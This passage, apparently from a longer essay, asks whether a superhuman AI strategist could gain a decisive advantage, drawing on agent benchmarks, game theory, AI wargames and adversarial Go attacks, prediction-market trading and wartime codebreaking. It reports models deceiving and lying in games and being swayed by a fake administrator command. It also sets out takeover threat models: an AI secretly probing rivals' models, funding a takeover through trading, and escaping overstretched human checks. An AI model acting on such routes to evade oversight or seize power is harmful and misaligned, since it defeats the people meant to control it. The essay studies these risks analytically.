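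In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It has to order stock in advance and pay for every visit to refill a machine. All five models made a profit in every run. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,000 yuan, compared with 211,000 for a rule-based program. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. The program used only information that the agents could also see, so this was a fairer comparison than the one in *CEO-Bench*.

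AI agents have improved since an early real-world trial in a newspaper's offices. Futurism reports that the agents running a vending kiosk there started with $1,000 and ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an Andon Labs simulation in which an agent runs a vending business for a year. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). These are still very small businesses, and the best agents in *AutoVend* and *CEO-Bench* performed close enough to simple rules that their planning can't yet be called superhuman.

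### When feedback can replace foresight

Long plans are fragile if every step has to work the first time. If each of ten steps works independently with probability p, the plan works with probability p¹⁰. With one retry, a step fails only if both attempts fail, so its chance of success rises to 1 − (1 − p)².

| Chance that each attempt works | Plan succeeds without retries | Plan succeeds with one retry per step |
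|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% |

If each step of a ten-step plan has a 90% chance of working, foreseeing and preventing half of the failures would raise the plan's chance of success from 35% to 60%. Noticing each failure and trying again would raise it much more if second attempts worked as often as first ones. Even if they worked only half the time, each step would have a 95% chance overall, and the plan would succeed 60% of the time.

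A planner that checks the results after every step can start each new forecast from what has happened, so its earlier errors don't keep growing. This partly answers the argument from chaos, because the planner only has to predict far enough ahead to cover the next step and the time needed to notice and correct a failure. A ship's captain can cross an ocean in three weeks without a three-week weather forecast by changing course as new forecasts arrive.

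The answer is only partial because some steps, such as a coup or a missile launch, allow no second attempt. Suppose nine of the ten steps each have a 90% chance of success per attempt and allow one retry, while the last has a 50% chance and allows none. The plan then has a 46% chance of success. Raising the last step's chance to 80% would raise the plan's to 73%, while making the other nine steps certain would raise it only to 50%. Foresight is therefore most valuable for the few decisions that nobody can reverse.

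Retrying also fails when the planner can't see what went wrong or doesn't learn from it. The effects of a bad education policy might not appear for ten years. In *AutoVend*, failures were obvious, but agents repeated them. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units. It corrected the mistake, then made it again on day 168. In 13 of the 15 runs, the agent's wealth grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, though changing conditions may explain some of this. In *CEO-Bench*, Fable 5 kept revising its strategy until late in the simulation, while Claude Opus 4.7 settled early on cutting costs and waiting, and never got back to its starting balance.

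Feedback also reduces the advantage of superior foresight. Without retries, the planner whose steps work 95% of the time is about 1.7 times as likely to succeed as the one whose steps work 90% of the time. With one retry per step, it is only about 1.1 times as likely to succeed. A rival with ordinary forecasts can therefore do nearly as well as a much better forecaster wherever mistakes do little harm and are easy to see.

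All these figures are valid only if a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, or at least if its chances don't depend on who saw the first. That may be true of a software update or a delivery, but it is much less likely to be true of an attempt to deceive or attack someone, because the intended victim will be ready for the next one.

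## Opponents who adapt, randomise and use AI themselves

Forecasting a storm does not change its path, but a rival who suspects that somebody can predict its plans may change them, hide them or choose between them at random. The third condition for a decisive strategic advantage, plans that survive opponents, is therefore harder to meet than one would expect from forecasting scores.

### Guessing a rival's next move

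Game theorists use a children's game, matching pennies, to study this kind of contest. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal their coins together. One player, the predictor, wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A predictor who guesses the rival's side with probability q earns, on average,

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

per round. Someone who guesses right 60% of the time earns 0.20 a round, and a perfect predictor earns 1. But the rival can toss its coin instead of choosing a side. Nobody can then be right more than half the time, so the predictor earns nothing. In weather forecasting, nature sets the irreducible error. Here the rival sets it, and needs only a fair coin and the discipline to obey it.

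In real conflicts, some options are better than others, so randomising well usually means choosing them with unequal probabilities. Suppose an army can attack a rich province worth 3 or a poor one worth 1, and the defender can guard only one of them. Attacking a guarded province gains nothing. If the attacker chooses at random, picking the rich province a quarter of the time, it gains 0.75 on average whether the defender guards the poor province (¼ × 3) or the rich one (¾ × 1). A defender with no foresight can hold the attacker to the same 0.75 by guarding the rich province at random three quarters of the time. Foresight therefore gains the defender nothing against an attacker who randomises properly.

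The two figures agree because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928), which covers any game in which two players have a finite number of options and one player's gain is the other's loss. Every such game has a "value". One player can guarantee winning at least that much on average, and the other can guarantee losing no more than that on average, though both may need to randomise to do so. These guarantees hold however intelligent the opponent is.

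Randomising doesn't help a player who starts from a weak position, because the best average result that player can guarantee may still be disastrous. It also stops protecting a choice once the opponent can see it. An army that takes weeks to assemble is visible long before it attacks.

The theorem also doesn't help a player who misunderstands the game. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes an AI agent that was winning a game of Civilization through trade and alliances. For a hundred turns it overlooked the spread of French culture, even though a player can win the game that way. By the time it noticed, it had no peaceful way to stop France, so it destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear weapons. France still won, by a route the agent wasn't trying to block. A superhuman strategist might similarly beat human governments by finding a route to power that they aren't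 watching.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Some forecasts become wrong because people believe them. Suppose a respected forecaster publishes a probability f that a country will be invaded, and the country prepares more thoroughly the higher f is, so that the true chance after publication is 0.8 − 0.6f. Publishing 80% would cut the chance to 32%. The only forecast that stays accurate once published is 50%, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. To find it, the forecaster must know how people will react, which makes this a causal forecast. Other forecasts make themselves come true, as when customers withdraw their money because of a prediction that their bank will fail.

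A forecaster can avoid this by keeping its predictions secret, but it has to act on them to benefit, and rivals can watch what it does. If a company always outbids its competitors by a tiny margin, they will soon bid differently. The company could hide its foresight by losing some auctions on purpose, but it would give up part of its gains.

Opponents can also behave predictably until they gain by changing. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Each turn, a model forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the one it announced. Payne scored the actions on a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without a deadline, and its forecasts in those games missed by an average of 85 points. It won only two of its six games with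 a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one.

GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out, and its opponents learned to expect restraint. On the last turn of one game, Gemini 3 Flash cited this habit and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accident feature turned into all-out war. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation, but it may have had nothing left to lose as the deadline approached. In either case, its past behaviour was a bad guide when a forecast mattered most.

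Claude was more systematic. At low stakes, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but once a crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced.

An opponent can also mislead a forecaster with true evidence. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) had language models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret "evil" team tries to survive among a larger "good" one. In one game, an evil player suggested that its team's leader accuse it. The good team executed that player, confirmed that it had been evil, and trusted the leader for the rest of the game, which the evil team won. An AI forecaster that studies a government's messages and troop movements would have to allow for true evidence that the government wanted it to find.

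### Poker and Diplomacy

The best-known AI victory in a game of bluffing depended little on predicting individual opponents. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker over 10,000 hands. Pluribus had developed its strategy mainly by playing against copies of itself, and it didn't adjust to its opponents' habits. It mixed bluffs and strong bets so well that the professionals couldn't exploit it. Nobody knew in advance that this would work, because the minimax theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to six-player games.

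The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics. Seven players control European powers before the First World War, make private, non-binding agreements, and then move simultaneously. In 2022, Meta AI's Cicero, which negotiates in ordinary language, finished in the top 10% of players who played more than one game in an online league.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports a later test in which Cicero won 20 of 24 games against people, and presents this as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. Copies of Cicero filled every seat that no human took, about four of the seven on average, so they would have won about 14 games even if they had been no better than the people. Cicero still clearly beat that number, and it also ended with more territory than people who played the same countries. But the human players could often tell which opponents were Cicero, and those who had played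 against it before were better at it. Once people know they are facing an AI, they can start to look for its habits.

Meta AI also built Diplodocus, which plays a version of Diplomacy in which players don't talk. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra saw it repeatedly abandon areas that people consider vital to seize others that were easier to defend. Opponents who relied on human experience would not have expected this. A superhuman strategist can therefore be hard to predict even if it doesn't randomise, at least until other players have studied its moves.

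### Language models as generals and negotiators

Pluribus, Cicero and Diplodocus can each play only one kind of game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose language models play full Diplomacy without special training. Larger models tended to do better, but between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. Instructions also mattered a great deal. One small model won three games out of ten with a basic prompt and nine out of ten when instructed to attack.

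Duffy and colleagues also had models try to win over six hostile powers, all run by the same small model. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake command from an administrator worked about as often as the best of these tactics, and shifted the other powers' attitudes more than twice as far. Newer models may resist such a crude trick, but a government that used one AI model for all its advice would have the same weaknesses in every department.

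*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu et al., 2026) compared people with newer models in a four-player game of conquest. Players see only part of the map and make private deals that they can break. Forty students and academics played 82 games in total, with one person against three AI agents in each game. AI agents then played from the same 82 starting positions.

| | Humans | Average AI agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
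|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

Four equal players would each win 25% of the time. Gemini and the humans did about equally well, although the humans weren't experts and had played the game only a few times, and the humans gave away much less. When O'Neill and colleagues told the average agents to bargain harder, their win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%, and telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. Agents that couldn't negotiate won only 12.3%. Almost half of the agents' success therefore depended on cooperation from other players, who could have withdrawn it from anyone who looked too strong.

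In bargaining, better models may help both sides. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated deals between companies and their suppliers, with agents exchanging only numerical offers. The strongest models achieved 98.3% of the possible joint gains, compared with 87.7% for basic models.

AI agents seem to need only fairly ordinary tactics to take a larger share in a negotiation. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that agents Green and Plunkett trained on eBay sales in 2022 did better than human buyers. The agents opened with more aggressive offers and haggled for longer, which any patient person could copy. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which reports on a competition with about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents, also found that established negotiation theory still applied.

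Models are improving faster at deception. Patel estimates from 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, beats Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, about 92% of the time. A seven-month lead could therefore matter a great deal against a rival that hadn't upgraded. All the players were AI models, so we can't tell from these games how well Astra would deceive people.

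The wargame results depend heavily on what the players are trying to achieve. Payne's models never chose any of the eight available moves that were concessions or surrenders. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers whose AI players set their own goals. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times and let players describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, so it is uncertain why their results differ from Payne's.

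Scoring rules can have the same effect. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game, models accepted one of 14 peace offers and three of 46 ceasefire offers. A win was worth three points and peace only one, so a player with a reasonable chance of winning was often right to refuse. A state would choose its AI advisers' goals, so games with invented goals can't show how often those advisers would recommend peace.

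### How weak programs beat superhuman ones

Being superhuman at a game doesn't make a player hard to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They trained an "adversary" by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had access to KataGo's response to any position, but not to the inside of its neural network. Because it trained this way, it learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes but not to play Go well, and it loses to amateurs. Yet with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it beat KataGo's superhuman settings more than 97% of the time.

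The adversary's main trick is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. Searching more positions helps only somewhat, since the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human experts have learned to use the trick without a computer. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five other superhuman programs with the same weakness, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

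Wang and colleagues measure such weaknesses by "exploitability", which is how far a player's result against its best possible opponent falls short of the result that perfect play would guarantee under the minimax theorem. A perfect player has an exploitability of zero, and an idealised form of self-play training would in theory produce one. In practice, KataGo had mostly played opponents that chose moves in much the same way as it did, and they had never used the ring.

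The weakness was hard to remove. KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training, and the improved program learned to beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained a new adversary with 6% of the computing power used to train the improved KataGo. The new adversary won 91% of games with a different attack, although it did less well when KataGo searched more deeply. The researchers also alternated attack and defence training for nine rounds. The final program beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but a new adversary won 81% of games against it after training with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program. They also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, and the ring attack worked on that too.

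A much weaker rival might therefore defeat a superhuman strategist, but the attackers in these experiments could play as many practice games as they liked against an exact copy of KataGo, which didn't change in response. A government can't lose to a superhuman strategist thousands of times and then start again. It could practise against a copy only if it bought, stole or downloaded the model.

A superhuman strategist could use the same method. Many companies and governments will rely on AI models that anyone can buy, so the strategist could practise against those models in private and attack once it had found a weakness. In such a contest, the side that keeps its own model secret and can get a copy of its rival's has the advantage, even if its own model is weaker.

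### AI chief executives against people with AI advisers

So far the opponents have been either people or programs. Barak and Edelman argue that a power-seeking AI would face both together, because people would use AI tools for every task whose results they could check quickly. They think an AI with long-term plans would have no insurmountable advantage over these people, partly because they expect foresight to matter less over long horizons.

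Barak and Edelman compare two ways for a company to use AI in its strategy. An "AI adviser" simulates the effects of a decision and justifies its recommendation by a measurable result. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. People decide, then check whether the market share rises. An "AI chief executive" chooses an entire long-term strategy that nobody can explain briefly, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen because of what follows in thousands of possible continuations. The company would have to follow the strategy on trust and would benefit only if it kept following it. Barak and Edelman doubt that company boards would agree to this.

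They add that checking a solution is usually easier than finding it, so people could understand and use plans they couldn't have devised. This argument works for many engineering problems but is less reassuring for strategy, where every step of a plan can look sensible to someone who doesn't see where the steps lead.

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence that AI advisers help. Players in a dozen games of Diplomacy received advice from Cicero on moves and messages. The advice let novices compete with experienced players and occasionally surpass them, and reading it could help even players who didn't follow it. But Cicero's advice was meant to help them win, and advice from an AI with its own aims might not be. People also tend to stop checking advice that is nearly always right, so an AI adviser could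 end up effectively running a company without the board ever having decided that it should.

Chess offers a precedent for people working with machines. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. People therefore remained useful partners for years after the computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But there seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017, presumably because the human partner would have nothing to add.

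The chess precedent only partly supports Barak and Edelman. Anyone with a top chess program can still compete with another top program by playing the moves their own program suggests. So people whose AI is as good as their opponent's may avoid losing, but they may have to let it make the strategic decisions. Barak and Edelman would reply that politics, unlike chess, lacks fixed rules and complete information. This could keep human judgement useful for longer, though not necessarily forever.

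Human approval also takes time, which matters most in fast contests. Present AI agents are often slow too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model took about 40 minutes per task in simulations of computer tasks, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A person has plenty of time to supervise one agent at that speed.

AI agents are also slow in real-time games. In September 2026, Ben Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* had AI agents play the war game StarCraft, and none rose above beginner level. Older models played it as if it were turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. The agent that won all 18 of its games took only about 13 actions a minute, whereas human professionals take hundreds.

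A slow strategist can write a fast program to act for it. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave language models an hour each to write a program that plays StarCraft. Programs by the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of their games against the three strongest programs written by people. With more than an hour, an AI could probably write much better programs. They would act too fast for a human to approve each move.

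The number of agents is a more immediate problem for human supervisors than their speed. A hundred agents that each finish a task every 40 minutes produce 150 results an hour. A person who spends two minutes on each result can check 30 in that time. The other 120 would go unchecked unless AI checked them, and AI checkers that are copies of the agents may miss the same mistakes.

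## Turning better predictions into money

The fourth condition for a decisive strategic advantage is that success brings gains in money or force. Markets are the most direct way to turn a forecast into money, because anyone who thinks a price is wrong can bet against it without building or selling a product.

### How an edge becomes growth

Suppose a bettor is offered one even-odds bet after another and wins 60% of them. Staking everything each time gives the highest average result, but a single loss ends the game, and the chance of winning ten bets in a row is only 0.6%. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out the stake that makes capital grow fastest in the long run. For even odds, it is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 20% of the bettor's capital. A win then multiplies the capital by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, so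 the average growth per bet is

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.02.

That is about 2% per bet, and the capital doubles in about 34 bets.

The same approach works for a prediction-market contract that pays $1 if an event happens. If the true probability is p, the bettor knows it, and the market price is m, the growth rate is

p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)).

This measures the gap between the bettor's probabilities and the market's. If p and m are equal, growth is zero, however good the forecast is. For a bettor who knows that an event has a 60% chance, the table shows what happens as the price of the contract rises.

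| Price of the contract | Best stake | Growth per bet | Bets needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 20% | 2.0% | 34 |
| 52 cents | 17% | 1.3% | 54 |
| 55 cents | 11% | 0.5% | 136 |
| 58 cents | 5% | 0.08% | 840 |

Halving the gap between a bettor's forecast and the market price cuts the growth of their money to about a quarter. A two-cent fee, or a rival who has already pushed the price up by two cents, cuts growth by more than a third.

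The bettor also has to be well calibrated. Someone who wins 60% of even-odds bets but believes the figure is 70% will stake 40% of their capital each time and slowly lose money.

Metaculus uses nearly the same formula to compare its bots with professional forecasters. The summer 2026 bot team had an average score of −0.26, which means it would have lost roughly a quarter of a percent per bet, before fees, in a market whose prices came from those professionals. AI forecasters that only match the best humans therefore have to bet against less accurate forecasters to make money.

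### From $35 to $2 million

Some AI forecasters seem to have found such opponents. The founder of Preseen, an AI forecasting company, told Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, the largest prediction market in the United States. This is the founder's own account, and people whose bots lost money are less likely to talk about it, but Alexander believes him.

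The money grew about 57,000-fold. Matching that growth with the 60% bets described above would take about 544 bets, or two or three a day, if none of them moved the price. With perfect foresight, it would take only 16, because a gambler could stake everything and double his money every time. Kelly imagined such a gambler, with a private wire that carried baseball results before the bookmakers heard them.

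The founder probably didn't make 544 bets of this kind, because the last ones would have required stakes of about $400,000 on a single contract. Alexander says that a skilled bettor can usually put only a few thousand dollars into a mispriced contract before the mispricing disappears. An AI system gets around this limit by betting on hundreds of markets a week.

Alexander asked the founder whether he could repeat the 57,000-fold increase, which would turn $2 million into about $114 billion. The founder said no, because Kalshi had only so much easy money and his AI had already taken it. Other people with similar systems were also starting to compete for what was left.

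The available figures support him. Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) examined more than 400 million trades and estimated that "takers", the traders who accept prices that others offer, had lost a net $583.5 million between July 2021 and May 2026. That total is only a rough guide to how much a skilled trader could have won, since some takers are skilled and win money from the others, but it is about 1/200 of $114 billion. On Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, fewer than 2,000 accounts made almost $500 million from November 2022 on, an average of roughly $250,000 each, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis that the Roosevelt Institute cites.

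### Why growth slows as the trader gets richer

Kelly's exponential growth requires the bettor to reinvest the winnings. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week. However skilled the gambler is, his money can grow only by a steady amount each week.

A market that can absorb only small bets has the same effect. Suppose an AI system makes 200 even-odds bets a week, wins 60% of them and can stake at most $3,000 on each. At that limit, it will make an average of $600 per bet, or about $6 million a year. That is a very large return for someone who started with $35, but making $1 billion at this rate would take about 160 years, and having more money to bet wouldn't help.

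The limit comes from price impact, the tendency of a large order to move the price against the trader who places it. Suppose that a contract trades at 50 cents, that its true value is 60 cents, and that every 10,000 contracts a trader buys raise the price of the whole order by one cent. The most profitable order is 50,000 contracts. It raises the price to 55 cents, so it costs $27,500 and makes an average profit of five cents per contract, or $2,500 in total. An order twice as large would raise the price to 60 cents and make nothing. A trader with $27 billion therefore can't expect to make more from this contract than a trader with $27,500.

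Large markets can absorb more money, but their prices are harder to beat. Crane and Strumpf's *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) uses Kalshi data to study $338 million of bets on the 2024 US elections. Trading on the leading poll-based forecasts would have lost money in every group of presidential contests. It would have made money on 24 races for the House of Representatives, where FiveThirtyEight's model was more accurate than the market, but those contracts attracted less than $250,000 in total.

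A forecaster also needs somebody to bet against. Crane and Strumpf cite a theorem by the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey, which implies that perfectly rational traders who start from the same beliefs would never trade, because an offer to bet would be a warning that the other side knew something. In practice, skilled traders make money from people who bet for fun, out of loyalty to a team or because they overrate their own judgement. The Business Index's *A Handful of Gen Z Traders Are Winning Big on Kalshi* (2026) reports that over 70% of Kalshi's traders lost money in six months. Some of these people would presumably stop betting if they learned that a superhuman forecaster was on the other side of most bets.

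### What trades give away

Trading also reveals information. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that market prices can't reflect everything people know. If they did, nobody could earn back the cost of research, since everyone else could learn the results from the price. People would stop doing research, and prices would no longer reflect its results. Markets should therefore settle where prices are wrong by just enough for traders to earn back what they spend on research.

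This theory implies that if research that used to cost thousands of dollars costs $8, and many people can buy it, smaller pricing errors become worth correcting and the profit from each one shrinks. A single AI forecaster far ahead of its rivals could still make more than its research cost, but its trades would move prices, and rivals would learn something from each move. It could hide by trading slowly through many accounts, but that would delay its profits and give rivals time to find the same errors.

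Competition has already changed who makes money on Kalshi. According to a study described in The American Prospect, traders who offer prices ("makers") gained an average of 1.12% per trade, while those who accept them ("takers") lost as much. In Kalshi's early days, before financial institutions began acting as makers, takers gained and makers lost.

Betting on a forecast can reveal it, and sometimes keeping it secret is worth more than the profit. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, reports that bets by insiders are giving away military secrets. The Roosevelt Institute mentions a case in which US authorities charged a soldier with using secret information to win more than $400,000 by betting on the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. For a government planning such an operation, surprise is worth far more than $400,000.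 A strategist seeking power would have the same reason not to bet on its most important forecasts.

### What AI traders have earned

Independent tests of AI trading are less impressive than the founders' stories. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) gave six leading AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money. One, a version of Grok 4.20, was up 15.5% in early February but ended down 20%, so a few good weeks of trading prove very little. Models that did more research didn't perform better.

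Part of the problem was the cost of trading. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between the buying and selling price is often two to five cents, so a model that buys a contract at 50 cents might be able to sell it for only 48. The models did better on Polymarket, where they could choose from all available markets, but they still lost an average of about 1% in a month. These were general-purpose models with simple tools, and they are now several generations old. The results don't contradict Preseen's claim, but they show that good forecasting isn't enough to make a profit.

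Better models may not make much more money. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that most events are like a game between two good sports teams, where a simple rule gives nearly the best possible probability. Its author had earlier compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues, and found that the markets were only slightly more accurate. If that is typical, even a superintelligence's probabilities would rarely differ much from the market's. Sports account for almost two thirds of the takers' losses on Kalshi, and a trader doesn't need superhuman forecasting to profit from amateurs who accept bad prices.

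Stock markets are far larger. FutureSearch claims to be beating the stock market by 25% with a "market-neutral" portfolio, whose returns are designed not to depend on whether the market as a whole rises or falls. Alexander acknowledges that this could be luck. Even if FutureSearch's investments outgrew the market by 25% every year, they would take 41 years to grow 10,000-fold relative to the market.

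Academic tests have had mixed results. A common problem is that when a model is tested on past share prices, its training data may include the outcomes. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a test in which researchers at Tsinghua University tried to avoid this by removing anything that identified the companies. From the start of 2024 to April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3% on Chinese shares, compared with 36.9% for the market index, while a Kimi model lost 24.2%. With such a wide spread, one model could easily have done far better than the rest by luck, and an investor in 2024 would not have known which to choose.

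QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) summarises a study by Steven Edwards in which a language model picked shares while playing 100 different kinds of investor. The combined portfolio returned 29.5% a year. QuantPedia attributes this mainly to the model's tendency to pick large technology companies, whose shares were rising during the AI boom. The 100 simulated investors also chose much the same shares, and any 25 or so of them covered 88% of the full group's picks. If competing funds use similar models, they may all try to buy the same shares at once.

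The strongest results come from markets where large sums are hard to invest. The CFA Institute reports that portfolios based on machine-learning forecasts of Canadian shares returned more than 20% a year. But the forecasts worked best for shares that looked cheap and shares in small companies. Many of these trade too rarely for a large fund to buy them without driving up the price.

### The Medallion fund

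The best historical comparison is the Medallion fund, run by the mathematician James Simons's firm, Renaissance Technologies. The fund trades using computer models of short-term price movements. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), it made an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. No other large fund is known to have done as well for as long.

At 66% a year, $1 million would become about $4 trillion in 30 years, but Medallion's total profits over the period were a little over $100 billion. Its managers found that their methods worked less well when they invested too much, so they closed the fund to outsiders, kept it to around $10 billion and regularly paid out the profits instead of reinvesting them.

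Renaissance also runs larger funds for outside investors. These funds hold shares for longer and have done much worse. In 2020 Medallion gained 76%, while the biggest of them lost about a fifth. The firm's scientists and computers were not enough to repeat Medallion's success on a larger scale. A superhuman forecaster might find profitable trades that Renaissance missed, including slower ones that can absorb more money, but it would reach the same kind of limit at some larger amount invested.

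### Whether money buys decisive power

An AI company or a rogue AI system with $100 billion would be very powerful by ordinary standards. It could buy data centres, hire thousands of people and finance political campaigns. But the US government collects about 50 times that much in taxes every year and spends more than eight times that much on its armed forces. Even someone who made profits like Medallion's in one year instead of thirty couldn't outspend a great power.

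Medallion's people used some of their money to seek political influence. In 2016 Robert Mercer, then one of the heads of Renaissance, was among Donald Trump's most important donors, while Simons gave large sums to the Democrats. Mercer may have helped Trump win, but he didn't control the resulting government, and public criticism of his politics contributed to his resignation from the firm's leadership in 2017.

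Governments can also take trading profits away. In 2021 Simons, Mercer and others agreed to pay as much as $7 billion to settle a dispute over taxes on Medallion's gains. In July 2025 India's financial regulator accused the trading firm Jane Street of manipulating share indexes and impounded about $570 million, though Jane Street denied the accusation. Even states can lose access to money they keep abroad. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

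A government can also close the market. Arizona has called Kalshi an illegal gambling business in a lawsuit that Fortune describes as the first by a state against the company, and New York is suing to shut it down, according to The Business Index. These gambling cases don't involve AI, but they show that a trader's income can depend on a court's decision.

A trading profit of $2 million would matter little to a great power, but an AI system acting for itself could use the money to rent computers and pay human helpers, provided somebody lent the system a name and a bank account. Trading could therefore supply the initial funding for a takeover that later relied on other abilities.

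A company can also profit from forecasts without betting on them. A manufacturer that predicts demand better than its competitors wastes less and sells more, and planning production doesn't move prices against it as large trades do. Its gains depend on the size of its business, so a very large company could make far more this way than Medallion did by trading. A government could also see and tax these gains more easily, because factories and warehouses are harder to hide than trades spread across many accounts. If the government wanted to take this wealth, the company would need another state's protection or enough influence over its own government to keep it.

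## What foreknowledge and cunning have won in past wars

Trading profits can't match the resources of a great power, but gains in military strength would also meet the fourth condition for a decisive strategic advantage. No AI system has fought a war on its own behalf, so the evidence comes from people who knew an unusual amount about their enemies or planned unusually well. Some of them beat larger forces, but historians still argue about how much of their success came from weapons, numbers and luck.

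### Midway and Crete

In the spring of 1942 Japan sent almost its entire navy to seize Midway, an American island in the Pacific, and to destroy the aircraft carriers that would come to defend it. American codebreakers had read enough Japanese messages to learn the target, the approximate date and the main forces. Admiral Chester Nimitz therefore had three carriers waiting north-east of the island. On 4 June their aircraft wrecked all four Japanese carriers in the attacking force, and the Americans lost one of their own.

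Japan's fleet was much stronger overall, but most of it was too far away to fight. In *H-006-1*, a US Navy history of the battle, Cox (2017) counts 248 aircraft on the Japanese carriers, 233 on the American carriers and 127 on Midway itself. Foreknowledge let Nimitz fight at a place and time where the two sides were about equally strong. The Japanese plan also helped him, because Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had kept his battleships several hundred miles behind the carriers. Yamamoto thought the Americans were demoralised and might refuse to fight if they saw his full strength.

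Surprise matters a great deal in carrier battles because carriers are better at attacking than at surviving attacks. Bongers and Torres (2017), in *Revisiting the Battle of Midway*, cite a rule of thumb from the naval analyst Wayne Hughes that one carrier's aircraft can, on average, sink or cripple one enemy carrier. Under this rule, the result at Midway depends on who attacks first:

- If the Americans do, they knock out three of the four Japanese carriers. The fourth knocks out one American carrier, and the other two then finish it off. This is what happened.
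- If the Japanese do, they knock out all three American carriers and lose none.
- If both sides attack at once, only one Japanese carrier survives.

Attacking first was therefore worth more than Japan's extra carrier. Surprise looks less important in Bongers and Torres's own, more detailed simulation, where Japan lost three carriers and the United States two when both sides attacked at once. But they set it up to reproduce the real result on average, which assumes that the Americans weren't unusually lucky. Every version also places the American carriers near Midway, where they probably wouldn't have been without the codebreakers.

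The Americans were lucky in at least one respect. By Cox's account, two squadrons of dive-bombers from the carrier *Enterprise* found the Japanese carriers by following a lone destroyer. A squadron from the *Yorktown*, which had taken off more than an hour later, arrived at the same moment by coincidence. The courage of the American torpedo-plane crews also mattered. They lost 42 planes, and only three of the 99 men in them survived. The crews' attacks scored no hits but helped keep the Japanese too busy to launch a strike of their own.

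The defenders of Crete knew even more about their enemy's plan than Nimitz did. In May 1941 British codebreakers at Bletchley Park gave them full details of the coming German airborne invasion. The defenders also outnumbered the attackers, yet they lost the island in less than two weeks.

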